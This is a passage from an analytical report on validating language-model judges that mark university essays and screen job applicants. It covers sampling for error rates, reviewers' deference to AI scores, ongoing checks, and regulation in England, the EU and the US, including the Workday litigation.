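Estimating a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 essays (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² = 456, where 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%). If the true rate were 20%, the same precision would take about 1,540 essays.

If the universities find 23 clear errors among 460 essays, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 7%. They could be confident that the true rate was below 5% only if they found 13 or fewer errors.

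A small group could have a rate of 15% even when the overall rate is 5%. Estimating the rate for each of four groups to within two points takes 4 × 460 = 1,840 essays. Estimating the gap between two groups to within two points takes about 910 essays from each, because both rates are uncertain. The universities should also sample each group separately. If second-language students wrote 10% of the borderline essays, a simple random sample would need about 4,600 essays to include 460 of theirs.

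At 20 minutes an essay, marking 460 essays twice takes about 310 hours, and marking 1,840 twice takes about 1,230. Marking all 12,000 once would take 4,000 hours, so the judge could still save time. But a department with 90 students could mark all its essays by hand in 30 hours, and would need about twelve years to collect 460 borderline ones. Casabianca and colleagues also warn that a ready-made language model may save less money than buyers hope once they count the cost of validation.

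### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Having a person approve each mark can spare universities some of this work only if that person notices and corrects errors. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers randomly labelled the score as a person's or an AI's, and separately made it too harsh or too lenient. They measured how far each expert's revised mark was from a fair one. The participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

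When a score was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair grade if the score carried an AI label rather than a human one (The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*). According to Silicon Canals, that gap averaged 1.38 points with the human label, and the AI label added 0.30. When the score was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label, and the AI label did not widen it.

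Teachers deferred more to the AI only when its score was harsh, and the extra deference was small compared with the gap that remained under either label. Some of that gap may reflect honest disagreement about what the work deserved. The rest suggests that seeing any score makes it harder to reach an independent one.

Experts can also trust a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not perform better on average when they saw them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, though the two overlapped. A historian who reads the same essay as a language-model judge could easily make the same mistake and count the judge's agreement as independent evidence.

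Warnings seem to make people more alert to AI errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could be wrong reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. These figures don't show whether participants corrected the errors they noticed.

The safest design is for historians to mark before they see the judge's score. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* proposes pairing one person with one machine, much as ETS did on the GRE, and having a human moderator settle large differences. If reviewers must see the score first, the university can secretly include some essays with scores it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers correct. The university shouldn't ask the model which essays need review, since Corsi and colleagues found that their models' stated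 confidence was uninformative.

### Checks that continue after launch

Students, questions and models change, so the evidence gathered before launch goes out of date. Each year the universities should have historians mark a random sample of essays from across the whole range of marks, without seeing the judge's marks. If they sampled only essays near the pass mark, they would miss an excellent essay that the judge had given 35. If the judge and a historian typically differ by 5 marks on an essay, about 385 essays are enough to estimate the average difference to within half a mark.

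Having the judge rescore a fixed set of essays can detect a change in the model with far less work. If two versions of the judge typically differ by 2 marks on the same essay, about 60 essays give the same precision, and people don't have to mark them again. The universities should run this check on a schedule as well as after announced updates, because companies may change models without notice. A new model could keep the same average but mark one group more harshly and another more leniently, or be vulnerable to a trick that didn't work on the old one. Before approving it, the universities should therefore also repeat the edits, the group comparisons and the double-marking near the pass mark. If the students change, the universities need to add new essays to keep the fixed set representative.

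Appeals protect individuals whose marks a sample check would miss. A historian who hasn't seen the first mark should re-mark the essay and explain the result. A successful appeal should also prompt a search for similar cases. If the judge rejected a correct date because of a misprint in the rubric, everyone who gave that date needs a new mark, including those who didn't appeal.

Studies of effects take longer. Casabianca and colleagues suggest surveying students about morale and anxiety and tracking changes in teaching and admissions, then comparing the results under human and machine scoring. Williamson identifies other risks that may take years to appear. Teachers who no longer mark exams may lose expertise they now bring back to their classrooms. A system trained on one year's marks may keep applying that year's standard of good work. Students may write differently if they know no person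 will read their work. To detect these effects, the universities need to collect essays and survey answers before they introduce the judge.

### Holding human marking to the same standard

Few universities have this much evidence about their own markers. Corsi and colleagues cite a study in which two people marked the same exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and the correlations between their marks ranged from only .47 to .72. Another study they cite found that experienced assessors in the same department interpreted the criteria differently. It can seem unfair to require seven kinds of evidence for a machine's scores when none is required for a lecturer's.

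Williamson discusses a version of this objection by Zerilli and others, who argue that human decisions are also opaque and that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard. Maclure replies that this compares a machine with an isolated person. Courts and exam boards know that individuals are biased and inconsistent, so they use training, shared rules, monitoring and appeals. Maclure's reply is a good defence of a national exam with trained and supervised markers. It is a much weaker defence of a lecturer who marks alone with a vague rubric, and some university marking is closer to that.

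The objection is right that a judge should not have to be perfect to replace imperfect people, which is why several rows of the worked example compare it with a historian. The same study tests the historians too, because the double-marked essays show how often they contradict each other. But weak human marking doesn't make the judge's marks valid, and it makes the judge harder to test because human marks are the main standard for checking it.

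There is still a reason to ask for more evidence before introducing a language-model judge. If forty historians share the marking of 12,000 students, a harsh marker affects about 300 of them, and colleagues may notice that those marks are unusually low. A harsh judge affects all 12,000, and there are no other marks to compare with. Students who retake the course would also be marked by the same judge again.

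If the judge passes the tests and the historians fail them, the universities have a good case for using the judge, even though some students will dislike it. If both fail the test that uses a second question, the universities should stop using one essay to decide who passes.

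## What regulators and courts require

Most rules require something easier to check than validity, such as a human decision-maker, a notice to applicants or a published selection rate. No law requires a university to gather all seven kinds of evidence proposed for the joint history exam, or every employer to show that its LLM judge picks good staff.

### England's rule that a person must mark

Ofqual regulates England's school exams and vocational qualifications, which produce about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it told all the awarding organisations it regulates that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make an AI's marks unfair.

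Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual would therefore have to change its rules before an LLM judge could count as an assessor, even if the judge passed every test of validity.

The ban was still in force when Williamson wrote in January 2026. Awarding organisations may use AI to check human marks, and Ofqual encourages research on this. Ofqual also doesn't count software as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the software can't adapt beyond them. It is less clear how this exclusion applies to an essay-scoring engine, because experts may choose the engine's features while a statistical procedure sets the weights.

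Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, but the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, requires their assessments to be valid and reliable. In November 2026 it urged universities to make sure assessments still measure what students know and can do, and said it could impose sanctions (EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026)). It was concerned about students using AI to produce high-scoring work, but a university would also struggle to defend an assessment whose LLM judge couldn't tell good work from bad.

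### Academic judgement without an academic

A student who thinks her essay deserved more than 62 usually can't get an outside body to change the mark. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgement, which the OIA defines as those where an academic expert's opinion is essential.

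Students can't dispute an expert's opinion of their work, but Jim Dickinson argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026) that universities could lose this protection when a machine marks. A student can still ask whether any expert formed an opinion, which is a question of fact that the OIA can investigate. In a case the OIA summarised in 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The OIA accepted the university's decision to trust the marker's account over a detection tool. A marker who had only approved a machine's mark would have a weaker account to give.

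Dickinson's argument is plausible but untested. A university could reply that the mark an essay deserves is a matter of academic judgement, whoever or whatever assigns it. Even if the student won, the OIA would probably tell the university to have an academic mark the essay, rather than choose a mark itself. Re-marking one essay takes little work, but every student with a machine-generated mark might have the same claim.

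A university might have a historian approve each mark to keep its protection, but Goulas and colleagues' experiment with Greek teachers suggests that approval is weak evidence of independent judgement. A historian who marks the essay before seeing the machine's score has clearly formed an opinion, though the university then saves little time.

### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems for certain uses that it classes as "high-risk". In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. In employment, they include filtering applications, evaluating candidates and informing decisions on promotion or dismissal. An LLM judge that awards degree marks or ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk.

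The education category also covers evaluations that institutions use to steer students' learning. A university that uses a language-model judge to assess drafts and decide what students study next could face the same duties as one that uses it for degree marks. The Act exempts some limited uses, and its preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished grading for inconsistencies. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, for example by using their personal data to predict their performance at work.

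The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

| | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks; examine data for bias; document the design and tests; state the system's accuracy; make human oversight possible |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it; keep its logs for at least six months; tell the people it helps to assess |

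Before first using such a system, public universities and other public bodies must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. Providers of education and employment systems generally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

Some of these duties come close to requiring validity evidence. Providers must set out their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", which resembles defining a construct. They must also test the system against measures suited to its purpose. But the Act doesn't specify what a mark's accuracy should be judged against. A provider could report only that its marks agree with human marks, and a program that counts words can sometimes achieve that agreement.

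Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. If a history department writes a prompt for a chatbot to mark exams, its university may have to produce the technical documentation itself.

None of these duties applies yet to providers or deployers. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities will have to comply by a later deadline. The amendment also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, which should help universities compare a judge's errors across ethnic groups.

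### The right to a human decision

Data protection law already limits the decisions that can be left to an LLM judge alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

An organisation can make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

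Having a recruiter click "reject" may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose scores effectively determine who gets an interview may be making the decision, even if the employer sends the rejection letter.

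Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person is meaningfully involved. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

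These rights can help someone whose application the judge misread. They don't require the organisation to show that its scores are valid, and a reviewer who trusts the scores may repeat the judge's error.

### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, the main federal demand for validity evidence comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Adverse impact means a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another. The usual test is the four-fifths rule:

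impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an LLM judge screens applicants for a customer-support team:

| Group | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

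Because 0.70 is below 0.80, the employer must change its procedure or show that it is valid. Under the Guidelines, the employer can show validity with evidence that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work, or that the test measures a quality the work requires.

The rule is only a rough guide. With so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. But if an employer interviewed 3,000 of 10,000 White applicants and 2,700 of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.90, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. The Guidelines therefore allow smaller gaps to count if they are statistically and practically significant, and they also allow for small samples.

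The idea behind the Guidelines comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The Court ruled that the law prohibited such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

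Congress wrote this theory, called disparate impact, into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. As in Messick's theory, a gap between groups is a reason to examine the score, but it doesn't prove that the score is invalid.

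### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued in June by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls the Guidelines unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The opinion presumes that selection procedures are related to the job, and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to it.

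The concern about incentives is reasonable, because in the customer-support example, interviewing three more Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.80 and might spare the employer a validation study. But the employer could also avoid liability without considering race, by showing that its scores predict good work. The Office of Legal Counsel's standard would make such evidence largely unnecessary. For example, a language-model judge that rewards letters for matching the job advert has a plausible connection to the job, even though tailored letters stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com.

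Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a response by former agency leaders, who object that the Supreme Court has applied the ban on disparate impact for many years without finding that it conflicts with equal protection. They also criticise the Justice Department for relying on a concurring opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, but federal agencies must still use job-related procedures (NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). In October, the EEOC sent the White House, for review, its plan to rescind its own version of the Guidelines. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

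Title VII would still apply if the Uniform Guidelines were rescinded. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring selection rates because applicants will still be able to sue. But employers would lose the detailed federal guide to what counts as good validity evidence, and those without such evidence would have less reason to fear an investigation.

### Audits in New York City and notices in Colorado

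New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each sex, race or ethnic group that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest share.

The law sets no minimum for this ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether high scorers do the job well.

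Few employers appear to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does.

Enforcement has been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas state auditors found at least 17 potential cases, according to results the state comptroller published in December 2025.

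Colorado passed a stricter law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. That law would have required employers to carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement, signed in May 2026, drops both duties (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026); Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

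Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool materially influences an important decision, such as whom to hire. Employers must notify people in advance, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, and offer correction and human review (Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). An applicant could have a wrong employment date corrected, but correction wouldn't help someone with accurate details whom a language-model judge penalises for unidiomatic English.

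### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, which sells screening software. They allege that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court's description doesn't establish whether the tool is a prompted language model.

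Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out applicants. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument at an early stage of the case, in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She held that a tool can take part in a hiring decision even if it can't reject applicants automatically. Her order let people over 40 join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

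In March 2026, Lin held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive (2026)). Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held the opposite. In June, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

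A ruling on evidence could matter more for validity. In May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and so attorney–client privilege protected it. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A vendor can therefore test its tool for bias under its lawyers' direction and keep the results from the people the tool scored.

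On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

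Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason not to treat a long run of rejections as proof that the software caused them. But people joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts of the two groups of employers would probably look alike even if the software made rejection more likely. A better test would compare rejection rates for similarly qualified older and younger applicants at both groups of employers.

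The court has not decided whether Workday's scores put older applicants at a disadvantage or whether the scores predict job performance. Even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity, employers have an easier defence in age cases than under Title VII. They need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which may take less evidence than showing business necessity under Title VII.

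### Could a random judge comply?

If an LLM judge scored people at random, its scores would be worthless, but with enough people every group would have about the same selection rate.

| Rule | Main demand | Could the random judge comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's marking rules | A person judges the work | Not as sole marker |
| Office for Students' conditions | Assessments are valid and reliable | No |
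| GDPR, Article 22 | A person takes a real part in the decision, or an exception applies | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Documentation, stated accuracy, monitoring and oversight | Probably not |
| Uniform Guidelines | Validity evidence if there is adverse impact | Yes, because equal rates trigger no demand |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A published comparison of groups | Yes, with excellent ratios |
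| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Notice, records, explanation and review | Perhaps, but the employer would have to explain its decisions |

Equal selection rates across groups are little evidence that a language-model judge's scores measure anything. If a judge wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants in every group, those applicants have little recourse under American discrimination law, because the judge treats the groups alike.

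A language-model judge that marks essays by length would be harder to detect. Under the AI Act, its provider could report close agreement with human marks, and a university might not discover the problem until students began to pad their essays. The Office for Students' conditions could apply to such a judge, but only if somebody investigated what its marks reflected.

The effect of a legal requirement for validity also depends on who checks the evidence. In the Texas districts' lawsuit, the appeals court accepted the approval of the state's own advisory committee. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an applicant's lawyers can hire an expert to challenge the employer's validation study. If the Guidelines are withdrawn and courts adopt the Justice Department's standard, many employers will have no study for that expert to examine.
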